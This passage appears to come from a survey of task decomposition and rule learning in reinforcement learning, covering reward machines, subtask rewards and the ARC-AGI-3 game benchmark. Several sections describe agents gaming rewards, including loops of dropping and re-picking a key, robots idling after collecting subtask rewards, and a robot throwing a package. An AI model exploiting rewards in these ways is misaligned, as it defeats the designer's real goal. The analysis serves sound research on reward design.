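Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2018), in *Using Reward Machines for High-Level Task Specification and Decomposition in Reinforcement Learning*, introduced the reward machine, a small diagram of a task's stages. In the slightly tidier definition that Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, later gave, it has five parts:

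- U, a finite set of stages.
- u₀, the stage in which every episode starts.
- F, a set of final stages, which end the task.
- δ_u(u, σ), the next stage if the machine is in stage u and the events σ have just happened.
- δ_r(u, σ), the reward for that step.

A separate labelling function, L(s, a, s′), checks each move and lists the events that occurred. In the general version, the reward can also depend on details of the move, such as how much force a robot used.

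The diagram for the corridor with the key has three circles in a row, labelled "no key", "has key" and "done". An arrow from the first to the second stands for "the agent enters the key's cell" and carries a reward of 0. An arrow from the second to the third stands for "the agent enters the door's cell" and carries a reward of 1. Each of the first two circles also has an arrow back to itself for every other move, with a reward of 0. An agent that reaches the door without the key follows the loop at "no key" and earns nothing.

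The agent chooses its action based on its cell and the current stage, so the machine also serves as the agent's memory of whether it has the key. Reward machines can include loops, branches and stages that the agent may complete in either order. They cannot count without limit, because they have a finite number of stages.

### Learning about every stage from one move

Suppose the agent steps from cell 4 into cell 5 without the key. Ordinary Q-learning records only that the move earned nothing. But the machine also shows what the move would have earned in the "has key" stage, which is a reward of 1. Toro Icarte and colleagues' algorithm, Q-learning for reward machines (QRM), keeps a separate table for each stage and updates all of them after every move:

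Q_u(s, a) ← Q_u(s, a) + α [ r_u + γ max Q_u′(s′, a′) − Q_u(s, a) ]

Here r_u is the reward the machine would have given in stage u, and u′ is the stage it would have moved to. If u′ is final, the maximum term is zero. With a learning rate of 1, the value of moving right from cell 4 with the key becomes 1 before the agent has touched the key. If the agent later steps from cell 3 to cell 4, still without the key, the value of that move in the "has key" table becomes 0.9. The agent may therefore have learned the way to the door by the time it finds the key.

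This works only if a move has the same result in every stage. If a locked door physically blocked the way, bumping into it would teach the agent nothing about walking through it with the key.

Toro Icarte and colleagues proved that QRM reaches an optimal policy if it stores its value estimates in tables and keeps trying every action in every state. Methods that train a separate skill for each subgoal have no such guarantee, because they train each skill without regard to what comes after its subgoal.

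The original experiments used three simulated worlds: an office grid with four tasks, such as delivering coffee; a Minecraft-like grid with ten tasks; and a box of moving coloured balls with ten tasks, in which the agent has to touch the balls in a given order. In the office, QRM soon solved every task optimally. The skill-based methods levelled off at worse policies, and ordinary Q-learning had not found the optimal policies after 50,000 steps. QRM also did best in the other two worlds, although the proof doesn't cover the neural networks it used for the moving balls.

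These tests suit QRM because each agent learns several tasks that share events, so a trip to the office during one task also helps with another. When Toro Icarte and colleagues later trained agents on only the hardest office task, the lead over ordinary Q-learning shrank. They also tested a simulated robot that had to run back and forth between two points. A version of the method with one network for all stages completed about nine laps in 1,000 steps, while a version that learned a separate option for each change of stage completed six. The first had learned to slow down before turning, but the second ran at full speed until it reached each point. When the robot only had to run past a series of markers to a distant finish, the version with options did better because it earned a reward at every marker.

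### Dividing a task among a team

A reward machine can also be split into smaller machines for different agents. Earlier methods fixed the split before training, using either a person's design or a rule of thumb. *Learning Symbolic Task Decompositions for Multi-Agent Teams* (Shah, Lauffer and colleagues, 2025) introduces LOTaD, a method that learns which split works best.

In one test of LOTaD, two of three robots have to meet at headquarters, and then the team has to visit two repair stations in any order. Part of the map has room for only one robot at a time, and the robots aren't told this in advance. LOTaD first lists the ways to split the task among the robots so that completing every part guarantees completing the whole task. It keeps ten of these splits, preferring those that give each robot few events and share them evenly. At the start of each episode, it picks one of the ten, favouring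 splits that have recently earned high rewards but still trying the others. All the robots share one policy, which receives the robot's own part and the progress of the whole task.

LOTaD beat two alternatives in all five test environments, including two kitchens where agents cook and deliver soup. One alternative fixed the split before training, and the other gave every agent the whole task. The comparison slightly favours LOTaD, because its curves show the best reward among the ten splits at each point in training.

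The robots largely failed at the repairs when they were not given the progress of the whole task as an input. A robot that had finished its own part had no reason to leave the narrow area, so it blocked the others. The number of candidate splits also mattered. Shah and colleagues suggest that a very short list may contain no good split, while a very long one takes too much exploration. Their method needs a person to write the original machine, and it assigns subtasks to agents rather than identifying the task's stages.

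### Repairing rules instead of retraining

In *Kintsugi*, Cao, Deng and colleagues (2026) write down the policy as well as the task. Their agent acts from a knowledge base of rules about objects, actions, goals and ways to recover from mistakes. A simple program applies the rules, so each action can be traced to specific rules. The team includes Delfosse and Blüml, who also worked on HackAtari.

A language model improves the rules between rounds of play. In one example, the agent carries an object to the right cabinet but keeps trying to put it inside while the door is closed. The language model uses the record of this failure to propose a rule: if the agent is holding the object at its destination, and the destination is closed but can be opened, open it. A checker confirms that the rule is well formed, then tests it. The rule must improve results on the cases it is meant to fix, or at least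 lead to cleaner play with equal success, without making protected cases worse.

On ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks, this process started with no task rules and reached 100% success after three rounds, which added 13 rules. The first round fixed 41 games about moving objects, the second fixed 18 that involve a lamp, and the third fixed 75 about cleaning, heating or cooling things. These add up to 134, the number of games in the final test, so the rules may have been developed on the same games used to test them. If so, the 100% is weaker evidence that the agent would succeed at new games.

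Cao and colleagues also gave the finished rules to a language model. The model solved 39.5% of the games without the rules, 50% with them in its prompt, and 97.8% when it could look them up with tools, so the rules accounted for most of its success. The gain was much smaller on WebShop, a simulated shopping task, where the agent succeeded 52% of the time, compared with 51% for the best earlier method.

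Kintsugi makes failures easy to locate, but it needs a list of the objects present and ready-made skills for acting on them. An agent that sees only an Atari screen would first need something to supply that list. On robot-arm tasks, Kintsugi succeeded in 68 of 75 trials, and most of the failures came from linking the written rules to physical movements.

### Subtasks written by a language model

Language models can also write the subtasks for an ordinary reinforcement-learning agent. The system in *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) takes a written instruction and a simulated environment. For a humanoid robot that has to deliver a package, a model that handles text and images lists four subtasks: walk to the package, stand behind it, touch it, and push it to the target. The model then writes several candidate reward functions in code, each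 a weighted sum with one term per subtask.

The system trains a policy on each candidate. The model then reviews videos of the results, scores each subtask from 0 to 1, and explains what went wrong. The system keeps the best candidate and revises the subtask wording and the reward code, for five rounds in total.

Lee and colleagues compared the Reward Design Agent with Eureka, an earlier system that revises reward code from numerical results alone. On 12 tabletop tasks, both did well, but only the Reward Design Agent plugged in a charger. It scored 0.95 out of 1 for following the instructions. On four humanoid tasks, the systems had similar success rates, but the Reward Design Agent followed the instructions more closely. For example, Eureka's robot threw the package to the target, which counted as a success.

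Reviewing the videos is a useful defence against a misspecified reward, because they reveal faults that the success rate misses. However, a language model also scored how well the agent followed instructions. The system had used similar video judgements to choose its rewards, while Eureka had not, so some of the system's advantage may reflect a better match with that kind of judge. The system also uses a billion steps of play for one tabletop task, with four candidates per round, five rounds and 50 million steps per candidate.

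### Splitting the reward of a language-model agent

When the agent is a language model, training often compares several attempts at the same task. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common method, scores each attempt by its reward minus the group's average and gives every word the agent wrote in that attempt the same credit. Suppose one attempt at a science experiment fails to collect the right materials, while another collects them but misreads the result. If both earn a reward of 0.4, GRPO gives them the same credit.

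Terzolo, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Decomposed Subtasks*, divide the reward before the policy update. A person lists the subtasks, and the agent grades its own attempt on each from 1 to 5. If g_k is the grade for subtask k and R is the reward for the whole attempt, the subtask's share is

r_k = R (g_k − 1) / Σ (g_j − 1)

The second attempt might get 5 for collecting and 2 for interpreting, which gives shares of 0.32 and 0.08. If the first attempt gets the opposite grades, the average share for each subtask is 0.20. The second attempt is then 0.12 above average at collecting and 0.12 below at interpreting. The agent also names the turn that decided each subtask, and the method concentrates the credit or blame around that turn.

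Which turns receive the credit matters. If all subtasks have equal weight, their differences from the average add up to the same total that GRPO uses, so the split would not change the update unless each subtask's credit went to the turns that decided it.

An agent can't raise its total reward by giving itself high grades, because the shares always add up to R. But when R is zero, the agent gets no credit for any subtask, even those it did well.

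| Benchmark | Task | Turn limit | Gain over GRPO, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceWorld | Text-based science experiments | 30 | 11.5 (95% interval 9.8 to 13.3) |
| FrozenLake | Crossing a grid with hazards | 10 | 9.8 (7.0 to 12.8) |
| HotpotQA | Answering questions by searching Wikipedia | 5 | Within noise |
| DeepResearch | Writing long research answers with four tools | 10 | Within noise |

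Terzolo and colleagues had predicted larger gains where an agent often does well on one subtask and badly on another, and the results fit this. But the intervals do not include variation between training runs. Unlike plain GRPO, the full method also lets the agent retry some failed attempts and learn from its successful retries, so the gains in the table cannot be credited to the split alone.

### How finely to split

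In the earlier game of 12 correct moves, closer subgoals greatly reduced the number of random attempts. This might suggest adding as many subgoals as possible, an idea Yin, Woo and colleagues (2026) tested in *StructRL* on 16 simulated kitchen tasks lasting roughly 800 to 2,900 steps. Their robot had already learned from human demonstrations. A language model divided each task into subtasks, and the robot earned a reward for each one it completed, provided it had finished any prerequisites.

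| Average number of subtask rewards per task | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 40.2% |
| 1 | 45.9% |
| 2.4 | 49.1% |
| 5 | 50.4% |
| 10 | 46.6% |
| 14 | 44.1% |
| 29 | 43.6% |
| 52 | 37.6% |

Using one subtask reward gave more than half of the possible gain, and using 52 did worse than using none. The difference in results between 2.4 and 5 subtask rewards is about as large as the variation between repeated evaluations, so either would be a reasonable choice for these tasks.

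One reason the researchers found for the decline is that very fine subtasks reward early movements, such as bringing the gripper slightly closer to an object, that may not lead to success. When they kept five subtasks per task but gave nearly all the rewards at an earlier point in the same movement, success fell from 50.4% to 47.4%.

The other reason is that many small rewards can outweigh the reward for finishing. Yin and colleagues set the reward for subtask i to

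λ_i = 0.6 / (1 + T/T_d)

T is the time the robot took and T_d is the average time in the demonstrations. A subtask completed at the demonstrators' pace therefore earns 0.3, so five earn 1.5 and 52 earn 15.6, while finishing the whole task earns 2. When the researchers capped the total reward for 14 subtasks, the success rate rose from 44.1% to 47.7%.

A designer can start with a few subtasks that each leave a lasting result, such as food in a bowl, and keep their total reward below the reward for finishing the task. An agent that starts with random play may do best with more subtasks, since it has no demonstrations to get it through a long stretch without rewards.

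### What can go wrong

Most of these methods need software that can tell when an event has happened. Suppose the corridor's detector wrongly reports the key when the agent is in cell 2. The machine moves to "has key" and gives a reward of 1 when the agent reaches the door, although the door is still locked. The detector's error has made a correct reward misspecified. *StructRL* avoids most such errors by reading events directly from the simulator. It rejects "approach the box" as a subtask because there is no clear test for it. Detection is less reliable outside a simulator, a problem that *Learning Robust Reward Machines from Noisy Labels* (2024) addresses.

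The written stages can also be wrong. If the designer left out "has key" and rewarded the agent for reaching the door's cell, the agent would learn to go straight to the door without the key. Requiring stages to follow an unnecessary order does less damage but can force a detour, for example if the agent has to collect wood before iron when either order would work. Toro Icarte and colleagues removed such restrictions from their Minecraft-like tasks. When Yin and colleagues replaced the language model that wrote their subtasks with a weaker one, the success rate fell from 49.1% to 45.7%.

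An agent may also collect the subtask rewards and never finish, as some robots in *StructRL* did by standing idle until time ran out. Potential-based shaping, a form of extra reward, removes any gain from stopping partway, just as it does for circling a lagoon. With a reward machine, the designer assigns potentials to stages instead of game states, so a move from stage u to stage u′ earns an extra γΦ(u′) − Φ(u). The best policies stay the same as long as every final stage has the same potential, normally zero. The potential also has to be zero when a time limit ends the episode.

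Toro Icarte and colleagues calculate the potentials automatically by treating the machine as a small game in which the agent can trigger any event immediately. For the corridor at γ = 0.9, this gives "no key" a value of 0.9 and "has key" a value of 1. The potentials are the negatives of these values. The table compares the resulting returns with those from a plain bonus of 1 for picking up the key. The last row assumes the agent can also drop the key where it found it.

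| What the agent does from the start | No extra reward | Bonus for each pick-up | Potential-based shaping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stands still forever | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| Fetches the key, then stands still | 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Fetches the key and opens the door | 0.59 | 1.49 | 1.49 |
| Drops the key and picks it up again forever | 0 | 4.74 | 0.90 |

Shaping adds 0.90 to every row, so the rows differ only in whether the agent opens the door. With the plain bonus, the agent earns the most reward by repeatedly dropping the key.

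In the office world, breaking a decoration ends the task in failure. The rule about final stages requires this ending to have the same potential as a successful delivery, so the agent receives an extra 0.9 or 1 for breaking something. Delivering the coffee still earns more, but the extra reward could temporarily mislead an agent that has not yet managed a delivery.

Shaping also doesn't guarantee faster learning. It helped QRM and ordinary Q-learning in the grid worlds, but made every method worse when agents learned all ten tasks with the moving balls. And it can't teach an agent a step that the agent has never managed. The idle robots in *StructRL* would have received another 2 in reward for finishing, so they probably stopped because they had not learned how to finish.

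## Agents that work out the rules and the goal themselves

Reward machines and written subtasks depend on someone who already understands the game. Other agents work out a game's rules, and what counts as winning, while they play. EMPA, from 2021, searches a fixed family of possible rules. The 2026 agents use language models, which can write almost any kind of rule, often as a program.

### EMPA's theory of a game

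EMPA stands for Exploring, Modeling, and Planning Agent. Tsividis, Loula and colleagues (2021), in *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning*, designed it to start, as people do, with a general idea of what games contain. It receives a list of the objects on the screen, their positions, and what happens when they touch. It then looks for the description of the game that best explains what it has seen. A description has three parts:

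- Objects: how each kind of object moves, for example at random, in a straight line, or towards another kind.
- Interactions: what happens when two kinds touch, such as one pushing, destroying or picking up the other. A rule can have a condition, such as holding at least one key.
- Endings: the ways to win and lose, each of which occurs when the number of objects of some kind reaches zero.

A correct description of the corridor with the key would be that the player picks up the key by touching it, the door disappears if the player touches it while holding a key, and the player wins when no doors are left. Moving the key to another cell changes none of this, so EMPA would need only a new plan, whereas half of the Q-learning agent's table became wrong.

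EMPA repeats four steps:

1. It scores possible descriptions with Bayes' rule, p(θ | s, a) ∝ p(s | θ, a) p(θ). Here θ is a description, s the situations seen so far and a the actions taken. All descriptions start out equally likely, so the best one is whichever makes the observed play most probable.
2. It sets itself exploratory goals, which are to bring together kinds of object that it has not yet seen touch.
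3. It uses the most probable description as a simulator and searches for actions that lead to a win or to an exploratory goal. Subgoals, and steps towards them, earn extra reward in the simulation.
4. It acts, and uses what happens to update the scores.

The second step deals with rare rewards. EMPA goes to a key to learn what keys do, long before it has found the door. When the researchers replaced this with ε-greedy exploration, the agent failed at many of the games.

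Tsividis and colleagues compared EMPA with 300 people and with Double DQN (DDQN), a refinement of DQN, on 90 simple video games. All the objects were plain coloured blocks, and the people knew only which keys they could press and that they should work out how each game worked. The measure was

efficiency = (levels won / levels in the game) × (levels won / steps taken)

An agent that wins all five levels of a game in 1,000 steps scores 0.005, over 6,000 times the 0.0000008 scored by an agent that takes a million steps to win two of them.

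EMPA's efficiency was within a factor of ten of people's on 79 of the 90 games. DDQN was more than 100 times less efficient than people on 67 games and more than 10,000 times less efficient on 22. In Bait, the player pushes boxes into holes to clear the way to a key that unlocks the exit. EMPA won all five levels in under 1,000 steps. DDQN took 250,000 steps to win two levels and had not won a third level after a million steps.

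EMPA had several advantages. It didn't have to find the objects in a picture. The games were written in the same description language that EMPA searches, so a nearly correct answer was always among its candidates. With only ten kinds of object there are more than 3.6 × 10^37 candidates, but these are still a tiny fraction of possible games. People usually finished within 1,000 steps, when DDQN is still moving at random by design. The comparison is therefore good evidence that starting with the right concepts helps, but we can't infer much from it about how EMPA would do in a game that its description language doesn't fit.

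### ARC-AGI-3: games without instructions

*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) introduced a set of games for testing whether an agent can work out rules and goals without being told them. Each game has at least six levels, shown on a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours. The player has up to seven kinds of action: five keys, an undo and a click on any cell. The games contain no words, numbers or recognisable pictures. The official prompt for language models includes "Your goal is to win" but does not explain what winning involves.

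In the game LS20, for example, the player has to reach a goal that opens only if the key, a figure in the corner of the screen, matches the figure on the goal. Some floor tiles rotate the key, and others change its colour or shape. The player has to find all this out by walking around.

Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept a game only if at least two of them completed every level. The foundation therefore says that humans can solve 100% of the games, though OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates the average tester's score at 48%.

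The score compares the agent's actions with those of first-time human players. If a level took the agent a actions and the baseline is h, the level score is

S = (h / a)², up to a maximum of 1.15

The baseline h is the number of actions taken by the middle-ranked person among those who completed the level. Exploratory actions count too, and *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out that an agent that takes twice as many actions as the baseline keeps only 25% of the credit. Each level's weight is its number, so later levels count more. Suppose an agent matches the baseline on the first three levels of a six-level game, takes twice as many actions on the fourth and never completes the fifth. Its score is (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 × 0.25) / 21, or 33%.

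This measures sample efficiency only narrowly, because it doesn't count the agent's thinking between moves or any training before the game.

### From 0.5% to 100% in eight months

The foundation, usually called ARC Prize, tests commercial models on 55 games it keeps hidden. The table combines ARC Prize's launch figures, the dated list on its *Results* page, its September analysis of GPT-6 Astra, and the figures for later models in Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*.

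| Model | Date in 2026 | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.50% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9 July | 7.78% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | 24 July | 30.16% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2 September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 13 October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 9 November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 17 November | 70.3% | 100% |

The two right-hand columns differ in the harness, the software that connects the model to the game. In the Standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and summarises the conversation when it grows long. ARC Prize's list does not name the harness behind Fable 5.2's 97.7%, but it gives the Provider Adapter score for the table's other models from September onwards.

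GPT-6 Astra's two scores come from different settings for how much the model reasons before answering. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* allows a fairer comparison, at matching settings. The Provider Adapter raised the score from 62.7% to 98.6% at the maximum setting, and from 35.2% to 96.7% at "none". Keeping what the model had already worked out raised the score more than having it reason longer about each move.

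A language model's weights don't change while it plays, so whatever it learns about a game has to be in its context, the text it receives with each request. OpenAI found that the official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. The model could still see its recent moves and some brief notes, but it had to work out most of the game again each time. The equivalent for DQN, which stores what it learns in its weights, would be to reset part of its network after every move.

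When OpenAI kept the model's reasoning and summarised old messages, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the 25 public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced only a sixth as much output. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares the 38.3% with Opus 5's 30.2%, but Opus 5's score came from the hidden games, which are harder.

The Decoder reports that François Chollet, who designed the benchmark, responded to OpenAI's results by saying that general settings available to every customer are fair, but a harness made for these games is not. In an early test by the foundation, researchers built harnesses while looking at three public games and then tried them on the rest. With one harness, Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another. The Provider Adapter contains no strategies for particular games, so its scores are a better measure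 of the model. Anyone choosing a model for real use should probably look at these scores first, since they reflect how developers intend their models to run.

With the Provider Adapter, GPT-6 Astra also used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. It wrote compact, almost algebraic notes, such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2" for a sequence of changes to coloured mechanisms.

### Writing the rules as a program

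Notes like these are hard to test. Schema, which Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Schema*, developed, is a harness in which the language model writes its rules as a program instead. The procedure has six steps:

1. Observe. The harness records every action, with the screen before and after it.
2. Write the rules. The model writes a program P that identifies the objects on the screen and predicts what an action will do: (ô_{t+1}, z_{t+1}) = P(z_t, o_t, a_t). Here o_t is the current screen, a_t the action, z_t anything the program needs to remember, and ô_{t+1} the predicted next screen.
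3. Test the rules. The harness runs all the recorded actions through the program and lists every wrong prediction.
4. Plan. The model specifies a target, such as completing the level or setting up an experiment. The harness searches for a route to it inside the program, which uses no actions in the real game.
5. Act. The harness carries out the plan one action at a time and compares each result with the prediction. It abandons the plan at the first mismatch.
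6. Revise. The model changes the program to account for the surprise, and the harness tests it against the whole history again.

Level 3 of LS20 is the first with a tile that changes the key's colour. In the researchers' simplified example, the program has no rule for this tile, so it predicts that an orange key will stay orange. The key turns blue instead, so the harness stops the plan. The model can then add a rule for the tile and search for a route that gives the key the right colour as well as the right orientation.

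On the 25 public games, Claude Fable 5 scored 58.7% in Claude Code, an ordinary programming harness where it could also write notes and run code. In Schema it scored 99.2%, completing every level with 57% as many total actions as the human baseline.

Zeng and colleagues then removed one part of Schema at a time. They ran these tests with a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, on the ten public games that take people the most actions.

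| Version of Schema | Score |
|---|---|
| Complete | 72.9% |
| No testing against the history | 62.3% |
| No search inside the program | 59.2% |
| Rules written in prose instead of a program | 58.8% |
| No stopping when a prediction fails | 52.4% |

The agent's most damaging mistake was carrying on after a prediction had failed. In level 2 of LS20, it assumed it could use a refuelling station more than once. It made 42 more moves after the first sign that this was wrong, went back to the empty station and ran out of energy.

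Correct rules are also not enough for efficient play. When the version without search reached level 5, its program passed all 252 checks against the history. It still took 233 actions to complete the level, compared with 65 for the full version, because the language model had to work out the route by itself.

The 99.2% score is weaker evidence than the scores on hidden games because harness designers can study the public games. The ARC Prize Foundation refuses to treat scores on public games as a measure of progress. Schema's results elsewhere help to answer this objection. On 21 text games with hidden rules, GPT-6 Astra at medium effort won 19 with Schema and 11 without it. In MazeBench, a world of 256 connected rooms, Schema learned how the player slides on ice. About 25,000 actions later, it used that rule again to plan a route through a room it had not seen before, whereas the Atari agents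 had no comparable knowledge to use in a new maze.

### The competition agents

ARC Prize also runs a competition in which agents have nine hours to play 110 hidden games on a single graphics processor without internet access, which rules out the large commercial models. The winner of the 2025 preview competition used reinforcement learning to predict which actions would change the screen, and scored 12.58% on three hidden games. When ARC Prize awarded an interim prize in June 2026, the leading agent was a small language model that explored the games by writing and running Python. The second- and third-placed agents chose their actions from pictures of the board. Tufa Labs, which built the leading agent, also won the final competition, with 72.56%.

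Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, describes another leading entry, which scored 75.56 on the competition's public leaderboard. Its agents try a few actions at a time to test an idea about the rules. They keep files of confirmed rules, rejected ideas and reusable scripts, which remain available when the language model's context fills up. The agents do not train any weights on the test games, so everything they learn about a game is in their context and these files.

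The language model had still learned from rewards before the competition began. In one submission, the system switched after six hours to weights trained by reinforcement learning. Frieder credits the result to many design and training choices rather than to a single decisive one.

An entry built on the same language model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, scored only 34.38. In *Guessing Without Momentum*, Aioanei, Lehmann and Vahdati (2026) used this entry to study how the model tests its rules, and found that the model could finish a level with a wrong explanation of what had happened. In LS20, the key turns when the player steps on a plus sign. In one game, the model saw the signal that the key now matched the goal but concluded that it had collected the plus sign. The goal would open under either explanation, so walking to it could not show which was right. The model completed the level and noticed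 its mistake only several turns later.

People more often went back to check. In 9 of 18 human recordings, the player turned the key a second time before entering the goal, which let them see again what the plus sign does, although the researchers warn that the recordings don't show why anyone did it. The model also failed to use things it had noticed. When it reached level 3, it mentioned the new colour tile in all four games examined, but in three of them it first walked to the goal with the wrong colour and lost a life.

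After further training, the model tested its rules far more often but completed fewer new levels in the same time. Adding a computed summary of the game to every turn also seemed to hurt. The model completed 41 to 43 levels in runs with the summaries and 45 in each of two runs without them, perhaps because the summaries took up space it needed for its own history. Tufa Labs likewise found that hand-made tools made its agent worse. Schema's checks helped with much stronger models and no nine-hour limit, so they may not help a small model.

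### An answer to the critics, or a concession

These agents work out a game's rules and goal from very little play and record them in a form a person can check, which critics said the Atari agents could not do. Schema's planning targets nearly meet the earlier criteria for representing a goal. A person can read the target, it describes an outcome in the game, and replacing it would change what the search looks for. Tsividis and colleagues note that EMPA's planner could also take on new goals, such as losing as quickly as possible, similar to the goals on the Frostbite list.

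But a readable goal can still be wrong. The language model chooses Schema's targets, and the program does not show why. A program that fits the whole history may also contain a shortcut. If the key were in cell 1 in every level an agent had seen, a rule that the door opens after a visit to cell 1 would fit all of them. The advantage over DQN is that a person could spot this rule by reading the program, and an agent could test it by looking for a level where the key is elsewhere.

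The games in ARC-AGI-3 don't test one part of the critique, whether an agent would prefer the goal to an easier source of reward. Completing a level is both the goal and the only thing that counts as success, so an agent never has to make a choice like the one between the race and the points in the CoastRunners lagoon. High scores therefore show only that a model can work out a hidden goal.

The results largely support the critics' point about efficiency. Kurenkov argued that agents should bring instructions or earlier experience to a game, and these agents bring a great deal of prior knowledge. EMPA starts with the concepts of objects, contact and winning. The language models have learned from an enormous amount of text, including much about games, and from reinforcement learning on other tasks. GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than people, but the run in which it scored 99.9% cost $18,817,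 or about $340 for each of the 55 games. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game before bonuses.

Hidden games prevent a model from memorising the answers, but a developer could still train it on large numbers of similar games. The ARC Prize Foundation suspects that something like this happened with its earlier puzzles, because Gemini 3 used their standard colour code without being told it. An agent trained this way would still be useful, but finishing a new game in few actions would be weaker evidence that it learns quickly.

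These results undermine the practice of training an agent from scratch on one game's score and expecting it to understand the game. The best agents of 2026 learned elsewhere first, mostly not from reward. The results do not refute the hypothesis of Silver and colleagues that reward is enough, because that hypothesis does not depend on training with one fixed game.

### Games that do not wait

In ARC-AGI-3, nothing moves until the player acts, so a model can think for minutes before each step. EMPA had the same advantage when it was compared with people, because the games paused for each of its moves but kept running for the human players. OpenAI's other examples of successful play, Pokémon FireRed and Slay the Spire, also mostly wait for the player.

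An Atari agent that makes 15 decisions a second has about 67 milliseconds for each. In *AtariBench*, agents trained for a specific game still mostly beat general models. Work on this problem includes *AutoPILOT* (2026), a harness for playing in real time, and *LiveCraft* (2026), a benchmark for long tasks in open worlds that keep moving.

Writing the rules as a program might help, because a program can run much faster than a language model can reason. Schema carries out a plan without consulting the language model while its predictions hold. But the games in ARC-AGI-3 are deterministic, so one wrong prediction reliably indicates a wrong rule. In Pac-Boy, where two ghosts move at random, exact predictions would fail on almost every step, and Schema would keep stopping. EMPA's descriptions suit such a game better because they give probabilities for random movement, and its planner looks only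 a few steps ahead when the situation is changing quickly.
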